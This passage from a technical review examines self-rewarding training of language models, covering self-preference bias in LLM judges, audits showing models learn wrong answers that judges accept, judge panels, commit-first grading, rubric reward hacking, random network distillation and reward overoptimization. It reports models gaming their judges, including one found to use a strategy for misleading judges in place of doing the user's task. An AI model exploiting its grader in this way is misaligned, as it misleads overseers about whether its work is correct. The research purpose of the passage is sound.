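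The copies also begin with identical weights, so they share every starting error. At first the ensemble's vote was only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. The difference grew to 4.9 points as the copies diverged, then shrank to 2.1 by the end of training. The selection step also did little to skip problems where the ensemble chose the wrong answer. It kept an average of 12.0 out of 16 attempts when the ensemble was right and 11.3 when it was wrong, though it reduced the noise on those wrong problems from 65.5% to 50.5%. Models from different families would share fewer starting errors, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that errors learned against one judge also transfer across families.

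### Whether judges prefer their own answers

The model's prompted verdict did worst in that experiment. One possible cause of bad verdicts is self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones from other models. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and more recent studies try to separate this from bias.

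In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models each compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math, coding and factual questions with known answers. In math comparisons where only one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answers more often.

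*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found less bias towards a judge's own answers in a larger model. The study compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three unrelated models, mainly on open-ended requests. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters overstated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion version by only 2.1. A large model can be nearly unbiased on average and still defend most of its errors, so this result is compatible with the 86%, which covers only a model's mistakes, while this study averages over all its answers.

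A judge may prefer its own wrong answer to a right one because it can't recognize the right solution, not because it favors its own work. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 35.5% and the difference only 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared with other models' answers, leaving 10.4% that might be genuine.

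Writing style can also give away the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed this cue in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by asking ten recent models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, without writing the story. The models then scored one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than the others', but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The researchers adjusted for quality and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that used just two neighboring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

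Telling the judge who had made the choices had a much larger effect. Choices labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled "another language model", regardless of who actually made them. A developer can easily leave such labels out of a grading prompt.

Other controlled tests still find a bias without labels. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judge models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Among tests that the code failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to predict a pass for its own code than for an unrelated model's. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the bias affected few of them. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, which showed no self-preference. In a separate test of instruction following, a majority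 vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared judges with human raters and unrelated judge models, and found a preference for the judge's own model or family in most of the pairs it tested.

These studies compare answers from different models, but a self-judging model usually compares its own answers. If it adds the same bonus to everything it wrote, the bonus cancels out in a preference pair or against a group average. The bonus still matters when an answer has to pass a fixed mark, as when a judge decides whether it is correct. Scoring errors caused by ignorance don't cancel out. A model that fails to detect the error in an answer of 15 may score it above its own correct answer of 12, and training then strengthens the mistake. For self-training, the 89.6% that Roytburg and colleagues subtract is therefore a bigger danger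 than the 10.4% that remains.

### When a model's own rewards disagree

A model trained on preference pairs has a second opinion that doesn't require a grading prompt. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of preferred answers relative to a frozen reference model, so one can read a reward back from that change:

implicit reward = β × log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + a constant for each prompt.

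If training has doubled one answer's probability and halved another's, the implicit reward is higher for the first, but the same model may rate the second higher when asked to judge them.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, checked how often this happens. They ran the self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B for three rounds. In every round, the two rewards disagreed on 48% to 53% of pairs, about as often as two coin tosses would. On those pairs, at least one of the rewards must have been wrong.

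Their remedy has two parts. At each training step, the researchers use both rewards to predict which answer in a pair is better. If one prediction has at least 70% confidence, an extra loss term moves the other closer to it. The model then trains only on pairs where the two predictions agree. They also average the judge's verdicts over four prompts and penalize long answers in the later rounds.

The next table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, before and after three rounds.

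| Reward used for Mistral-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Both internal rewards, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

Scores on school math and general knowledge hardly changed, so the gain was in how well the model answered open-ended requests. On a benchmark with known preferences, the two rewards were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed than either was alone, which suggests that agreement is a useful sign of correctness. But both rewards come from the same weights, and training pushes them closer together. If one is confidently wrong about a pair, training can pull the other toward the same error, and the misjudged pair then passes the filter.

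In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders. If the verdict depended on the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

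On a separate set of ambiguous moral questions, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing of a problem more often. It still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before. The reward had favored words such as "must" and "should", and the model had learned to sound decisive. Putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced the order effect more than the training did, to 2.1%.

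### Evidence that would show correction

An answer key can show whether self-training corrects errors, as long as it is used only for measurement. The most informative problems are those where the model's first majority answer is wrong, because sharpening alone would strengthen that answer. Researchers would count how many of these problems the model later gets right, and how many it first got right but later gets wrong. In the single-problem runs by He and colleagues, training corrected two answers and made one right answer wrong, which is too few cases to support a conclusion.

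Such a count also needs controls for improvements unrelated to correcting errors. Better formatting can get an answer marked right that was previously marked wrong, so researchers should compare the answers themselves. A run with random rewards would show whether training helps regardless of what it rewards. Tan and colleagues ran this control on their arithmetic problems, and accuracy did not improve.

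A more direct test would plant the errors. Researchers could train a model to give false answers, confirm that it both gives them and marks them correct when judging, and then train it on its own verdicts. Some planted errors should conflict with other things the model has learned, such as a wrong product that it could check by repeated addition. Others should be isolated, such as a false birth date for an obscure person. If the conflicting errors faded over several runs and the isolated ones did not, the model would be using other things it had learned to correct errors. If both kinds grew stronger, its verdicts would only be confirming the answers it already gave.

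## Whether the model becomes more correct or only more convincing

A model trained on its own judgments of its answers can increase its reward by getting more answers right or by writing wrong answers that its judge accepts. Even if it can't set its own grade, as Africa and Ting's models could, it can learn what gets a good grade. The reward rises whether the model becomes more correct or only more convincing, so telling which happened requires an answer key that isn't used in training.

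### An audit with a hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou, reports such an audit. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on school math problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Direct preference optimization then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou checked its final answers on 1,319 test problems against an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw.

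Zhou restricted the model's reasoning by allowing only a final answer and a short explanation. This kept its accuracy near 20%, compared with 76% to 88% in the tests with ordinary reasoning.

Training raised the judge's pass rate, the share of all answers it accepted, from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy was 0.209 before training and 0.202 afterward. The difference between the pass rate and the accuracy is the judge–truth gap. Let A be the accuracy, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

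pass rate = A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR,

and subtracting A gives

gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × (1 − TPR).

Before training, the judge accepted 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, which gives a gap of 0.51. So most of the final gap of 0.735 was there from the start. Training added the rest, mainly by raising the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to about 91%.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts everything, which puts its ceiling at 1 − A, where A is the accuracy before training. Here A was 0.209, so the ceiling was 0.791, and the observed gap reached 93% of it. The bound is mostly arithmetic, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It could fail only if training lowered the accuracy. The more informative result is how close the gap came to the ceiling.

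| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, math, reasoning restricted | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, math, reasoning restricted | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, math, ordinary reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

With ordinary reasoning, the gaps on school math were only about 0.09 to 0.13, because a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers that could be mistaken for right ones.

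The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient. To test this, Zhou gave the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a sample of 128 problems, this judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic.

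A control experiment used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap changed by less than 0.01. With the judge's reward, the pass rate on the same test rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat, so the effect came from the judge's reward and not the training method. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

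### Errors that several judges accept

A model might learn the quirks of one judge, in which case a different judge would catch its errors. Zhou gave the 4B model's wrong answers to judges of other families and sizes, none of which were used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
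| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Zhou argues that no panel of such judges can solve the problem, because without an answer key they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they tend to accept the same answers, the rate is 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, it rises to 73%.

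In general, if s is the plausibility of an answer and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the judges' chances of accepting a wrong one, then

average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ average of q₁(s) × average of q₂(s) × average of q₃(s),

as long as each chance never falls when plausibility rises and the judges have no other source of agreement. Requiring a majority instead of a unanimous vote doesn't help, since more plausible answers still get through more easily.

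The judges' errors overlapped less than in the example. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, while three independent judges with the same error rates would all have accepted about 497. Most of the panel's failures therefore came from its members' leniency, and shared errors added about 84 more. Training the model directly against the panel gives better evidence of a common weakness. The share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Tan and colleagues used a different kind of ensemble, whose members solved each problem and voted with their own answers.

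Other research finds that judges make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member on tests of language understanding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more errors with each other, as do models from the same developer, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel less diverse.

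Several judges can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. The training set had 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, and one strict judge rejected 11 of them. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former capitals that it could answer before. With refusals blocked, it still got 94% of those questions right. Training with a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss of answers.

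In the same study, a wrong answer that the judge had accepted usually affected only its own question, whereas in Zhou's study the model's errors became more convincing on unseen problems. The results may differ because a model that writes out solutions can learn a generally persuasive way of writing them, which a one-word answer leaves little room for. Consistent with this, Yue and Vance also found that rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

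### Committing to an answer first

In Zhou's test, a judge told to solve the problem itself before scoring still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Another procedure required the judge to write down its own answer first and accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time. A Llama judge under the same rule accepted 3.5%.

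A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them on its own, so the limit was 7%. The false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above that, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, regardless of its instructions.

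The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of committing first. The ordinary judge had to fit its whole reply into 256 tokens and give the score before the explanation. If the prompt telling it to solve the problem kept that format, the judge had little chance to work through the problem before scoring.

Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the model's accuracy stayed flat, so the stricter reward kept the model from becoming more convincing but did not make it more correct.

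The judge had a large advantage in these tests, because it solved 93% of the problems while the restricted model solved about 20%. If the same model wrote and judged with equal room to reason, it would often make the same mistakes when judging. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the model answers 15 on 60% of its attempts and 12 on the rest. A judge that solves the problem once in the same way will accept 15 more often than 12, so training will strengthen the mistake, as it would if the reward came from a majority vote.

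The remedy also needs a judge that can do the task. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each coding problem and used hidden tests to check which programs were correct. Committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge. The remedy also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most advice.

Simonds and colleagues also limited persuasion by showing the judge only the solution, without the surrounding commentary. On simple integrals with known answers, the judge accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about 10% of the time each, and the model still improved. On Countdown, the same precaution did not always prevent the model from exploiting the judge.

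### Stronger judges and judges that reason

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against separate frozen judges and let the models write out their solutions. Average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge, although the judges accepted more and more answers. Training the larger model on the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

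Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, the 1.5B Qwen judge accepted 99% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers, the 3B judge 86% and the 7B judge 47%. Size mattered less across families, since a 7B OLMo judge accepted 89%. Wang also found less transfer between judges than Zhou did. A Llama judge accepted almost none of the errors that the smallest Qwen judge had accepted, and only some of those that the larger Qwen judges had accepted.

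In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges that mark answers against a written list of criteria. They measured the share of a model's newly earned credits on these criteria that three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge about equally. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, evaluators who did not use the list preferred its answers from before training, because the criteria rewarded completeness more than accuracy or relevance.

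Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether judges do better if they reason before scoring. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges scored responses directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests for up to 1,200 steps, using the judges' scores as rewards.

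Models trained against non-reasoning judges earned nearly perfect scores from them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it consistently used a strategy for misleading judges instead of doing what the user had asked. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

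A stronger judge kept out of training is therefore a poor substitute for a hidden answer key. Testing the judges beforehand would not have shown the difference between them either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14B judge without reasoning scored 0.88 and a 4B judge with reasoning scored 0.86.

### When the model can reason normally

The largest gaps in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and restricted reasoning. The restriction was used to make the models fail often, which hard problems can also do. In the coding test, a 1.7B model reasoned at full length, and about 30% of its programs passed the hidden tests. When its own judge picked a favorite from 16 attempts, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The test involved selection without any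 training, but it shows that unrestricted reasoning doesn't prevent a large gap.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, come closest to a frontier-scale test. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model could reason privately before writing the solution that the judge saw. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from just below 67% to a peak of 72.6%. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, so the model was becoming more convincing without becoming more correct. Training on the answer key instead raised accuracy to 77.3%.

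The researchers also had the model play a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. They had to limit the length of the criticism because, without a limit, the critic soon learned to earn reward by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments.

A short run can end before the decline appears. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that training with a judge built on the same base model as the learner raised accuracy on a set of 500 math problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly the result of training with the answer key. The run lasted 100 steps, so it shows that a model can learn from such a judge, but not that the improvement would have lasted.

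Problem difficulty also matters in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which planted a few known tricks for fooling judges in a small model and then trained it against seven judges. The model came to exploit at least one trick in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. On a hard problem, a wrong answer that the judge accepts may be the only attempt in its group to earn a reward, so group relative policy optimization reinforces it strongly. Control runs without the planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so a vulnerable judge does little harm if the model never finds the weakness.

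### The likeness to the noisy television

A language model that learns to write convincing errors resembles the curious agent that Burda and colleagues gave a television remote. Both find inputs that their scorer overrates. The agent earns curiosity reward for switching to a random channel, although there is nothing to learn from it, and the language model earns reward for wrong answers that are plausible enough for the judge to mark as correct.

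A scorer's mistake about the television is easier to detect than a judge's mistake about a convincing error. The prediction error doesn't fall with more visits to the television, and an experimenter can see that the agent isn't getting through the maze. When a judge accepts convincing errors, more training raises the pass rate just as it would if the answers were getting better, so the learner gets no sign of the mistake and the experimenter sees a model that appears to be improving.

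### A test at frontier scale

None of these experiments trained a frontier-scale model on its own verdicts. Some developers of large models report that the models judge their own work poorly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier found errors, until its developers rewarded it for reporting them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that advanced reasoning models often have difficulty assessing their own attempts without known answers. If a model judges itself leniently, a large gap could open between its verdicts and its actual correctness, but only training on those verdicts would show whether the model learns to exploit the leniency.

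A decisive test would let a frontier-scale model reason at normal length on problems it solves about half the time, so the gap could reach 0.5. The problems would need a check that persuasion can't affect, such as hidden tests for programs. One copy of the model would train on its own verdicts, another on verdicts from a judge that commits to an answer first, and a third on the hidden tests. Each condition would need several runs, since two of the five Gemma runs showed no inflation. The runs would also have to continue well past the point where accuracy peaks.

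At intervals, the researchers would measure accuracy on new problems and the share of wrong answers that a frozen copy of the starting judge accepts. If the first copy's accuracy rose as fast as it does with training on the hidden tests, and the frozen judge's acceptance of wrong answers did not rise, the results from small models would not hold at larger scale. If accuracy stalled or fell while the judge accepted a growing share of wrong answers, the problem would persist at larger scale. The second copy would show whether committing first still works when the judge is no better at the task than the model it is judging.

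## Whether to freeze the reward, let it learn, or tie it to an outside check

Developers can freeze the scorer, update it along with the learner, or correct it against something the learner did not produce. A frozen scorer has blind spots that the learner can exploit throughout training, but one that keeps learning can become more lenient. Curiosity researchers faced a similar choice, and a 2018 method froze one half of the reward while the other half kept learning.

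### A fixed question with a fading reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give a curious agent a prediction problem that never changes. A target network with random weights, which nobody trains, turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). A predictor network, f̂, learns to produce the same list from the same observation. The reward is the squared distance between the two lists,

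reward = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²,

where θ stands for the predictor's parameters.

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor's error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones, even though the target's numbers have no meaning of their own. The researchers checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

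Prediction error is a good reason to explore only when it comes from a lack of data. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, and the predictor can represent that network, so randomness in the target's output and the predictor's lack of capacity no longer contribute to the reward.

The table gives average final scores in four Atari games where rewards are rare. All the agents also received the game's own reward. The third column is for an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting features of the next observation.

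| Game | Random network distillation | Next-observation error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent in the third column ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through, and its prediction error there never fell. Random network distillation avoided this version of the noisy-television problem because it doesn't predict what will happen next.

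Random network distillation can still be distracted by some kinds of noise, because the target's output is a fixed function of the observation, and the observation can be random. A coin display has only two pictures, which the predictor soon learns, but a screen of static hardly ever shows the same picture twice. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, an agent that applied random network distillation to the pixels finished with an error of 6.84 on the learnable half, almost as bad as the 7.11 for an agent rewarded with ordinary prediction error. When the two networks received the agent's position instead, the error was 2.22, slightly better than random movement.

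How fast the bonus fades is also hard to control. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the rate depends on how the predictor trains and has no simple relation to the number of visits. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of a game in parallel, they held the predictor's batch size constant so that the bonus faded at the same rate while the policy learned from more data.

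Novel situations are also not always useful ones. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because it had rarely survived such situations before. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the agent seldom saved the two keys it needed for the last two doors. Opening an easier door brought an immediate reward.

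### A frozen judge does not fade

A frozen judge gives the same answer the same score throughout training, so a trick that wrongly earns full marks will earn them every time. With a curiosity reward, by contrast, a repeated trick usually becomes familiar to the agent and stops earning reward.

Freezing the reward makes experiments easier to interpret. One design in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores answers with a fixed judge model and a fixed linear classifier, so only the policy changes during training. GPT-4o, a different model, grades the final answers. In the comparison run, written verdicts from Qwen3-8B supplied the reward, and the trained model scored 0.594, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.523 to 0.662. With an interval that wide, a small decline could go undetected. A second judge also protects only against errors it doesn't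 share with the first.

Training a policy too long against a frozen scorer is called over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learned from those labels, and the policy was then trained to maximize the smaller model's score. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then leveled off or fell. Larger policies gained less from this training, but the gap between the smaller model's score and the gold score was about the same as for smaller policies, and the gold score peaked at a similar KL divergence.

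More data and larger reward models reduce overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that scaling up is not always feasible, because reward models usually start from language models that required extensive pretraining.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the data helps. Suppose the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy stays within a KL divergence of K, then the average gain in true quality is at most

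σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, and the reward model has no information about the rest. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as much data raises it by only 12%, to 4.7σ. K should therefore grow with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one lets the policy move further with no more information about which answers are good.

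The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

The formula doesn't directly apply to a frozen self-judge, which hasn't learned from a set of comparisons that can be counted, but the reasoning behind the formula still applies. The judge has a fixed amount of information about which answers are better, and once the policy has used all of it, further increases in score have to come from the judge's mistakes.

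### Letting the reward learn

If the judge improves along with the model, its feedback may stay informative. In 2025, researchers tested this idea with self-rewarded training, which uses the current model's majority vote as the reward. Early in training, the model solved more reasoning problems, its votes became better training labels for the next round, and it did about as well as a model trained on the answer key.

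After longer training, performance collapsed suddenly and completely. On DAPO, the set of about 17,000 competition-style problems that He and colleagues also used, the language model began to write random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question, such as "the solution is 1". This is an easy way to make all the attempts agree. Ding's model, in which one shared preference takes over every problem, describes this outcome better than the theorem in which the answer initially favored for each problem stays the favorite.

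The researchers tried three remedies.

**Stopping early.** In one study, researchers set aside 1% of the problems with their correct answers and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labeled sample was enough to choose the stopping point. Like the Model Collapse Step, this method uses the correct answers to monitor training without using them as the reward.

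**Fixing the votes in advance.** The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B voted on every problem once, and training used those votes throughout. Training was much more stable than when the votes were updated, and it reached about the same accuracy. This is a simple case of the counterfactual repair, since the learner can't change the untrained model's votes.

Training on only the third of the problems that the starting model found easiest kept improving the model for three full passes. The model then performed almost as well as one trained with the answer key on the whole set. Choosing problems by how large a majority of the model's answers agreed, which doesn't require an answer key, worked as well as choosing them by the model's true success rate.

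The success of fixed votes weakens the case for a reward that learns. If better votes were driving the improvement, the model with updated votes should have outperformed the one with fixed votes, but it only did equally well before becoming unstable. The test used one base model, so it doesn't show that updating never helps. Fixed votes can also fail, as they did in the extreme test by He and colleagues, where they drove accuracy to zero.

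The easy problems also leave out much of what a model most needs to learn. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that the correct answer to a complex problem is often in the minority, so a filter that keeps only large majorities will discard many problems that the model occasionally solves. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, keep more information by using the whole distribution of answers. They penalize overconfident attempts and give less weight to problems on which the attempts disagree. This should slow the feedback loop, but the distribution still comes from the model.

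A reward can also alternate between learning and staying frozen. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for agents that use tools on open-ended tasks, tests its reward against counterexamples before using it. It accepts a repair only if the repaired reward also handles the counterexamples collected earlier. The reward then stays frozen while in use. This keeps known faults from returning, but an agent can still find a fault that none of the counterexamples covers.

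### Correcting the judge from outside

A model can't influence an answer key, but the key checks only the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a proof often has no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore describes a language model that grades proofs, with scores from human experts as the outside check.

Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fundamentally wrong. The problems came from a pool of 17,503 contest problems. The verifier read each proof, listed its faults and predicted the mathematician's score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, so predicting 0.5 for a perfect proof earned 0.5.

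The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed. The developers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, trained a second model on those grades to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the second model also measured that quality, so part of the rise could come from analyses that it overrates.

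The proof-writing model had to grade its own work as well. Its reward was

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-analysis),

provided that it followed the required format. The table shows the result when the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
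| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Africa and Ting's experiment, a model could earn full marks by giving itself a high grade. Here, a high grade for a bad proof earns nothing, while admitting the failure earns 0.24. But this scheme treats agreement with the verifier as honesty, so if both models miss the same error, a bad proof and the false claim that it is correct together earn 1.

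As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The developers gradually automated the labels:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several further checks vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses pass this vote, the proof gets that lowest score.
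4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. The developers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

The verifier first learned from expert scores, but in the last two rounds these model-produced labels replaced human ones entirely. The writer also started each round from the verifier's checkpoint, and later verifiers started from a checkpoint that combined writing and verifying skills.

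The developers published the grading rules and the weights in the reward. They state that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but their description of the procedure omits the rate of agreement and the number of analyses and checks per proof. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much error the last two rounds introduced.

The strongest evidence that the method worked is the model's performance on competition problems. Human experts gave its best proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the top human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results required a large search, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. They show that the verifier was good enough to guide the search. But the main experiments don't include a run with a frozen verifier, so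 they don't show how much retraining the verifier helped.

He and colleagues class this system as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof assistants. Unlike those tools, the verifier needed retraining, because the writer's errors were becoming harder to catch.

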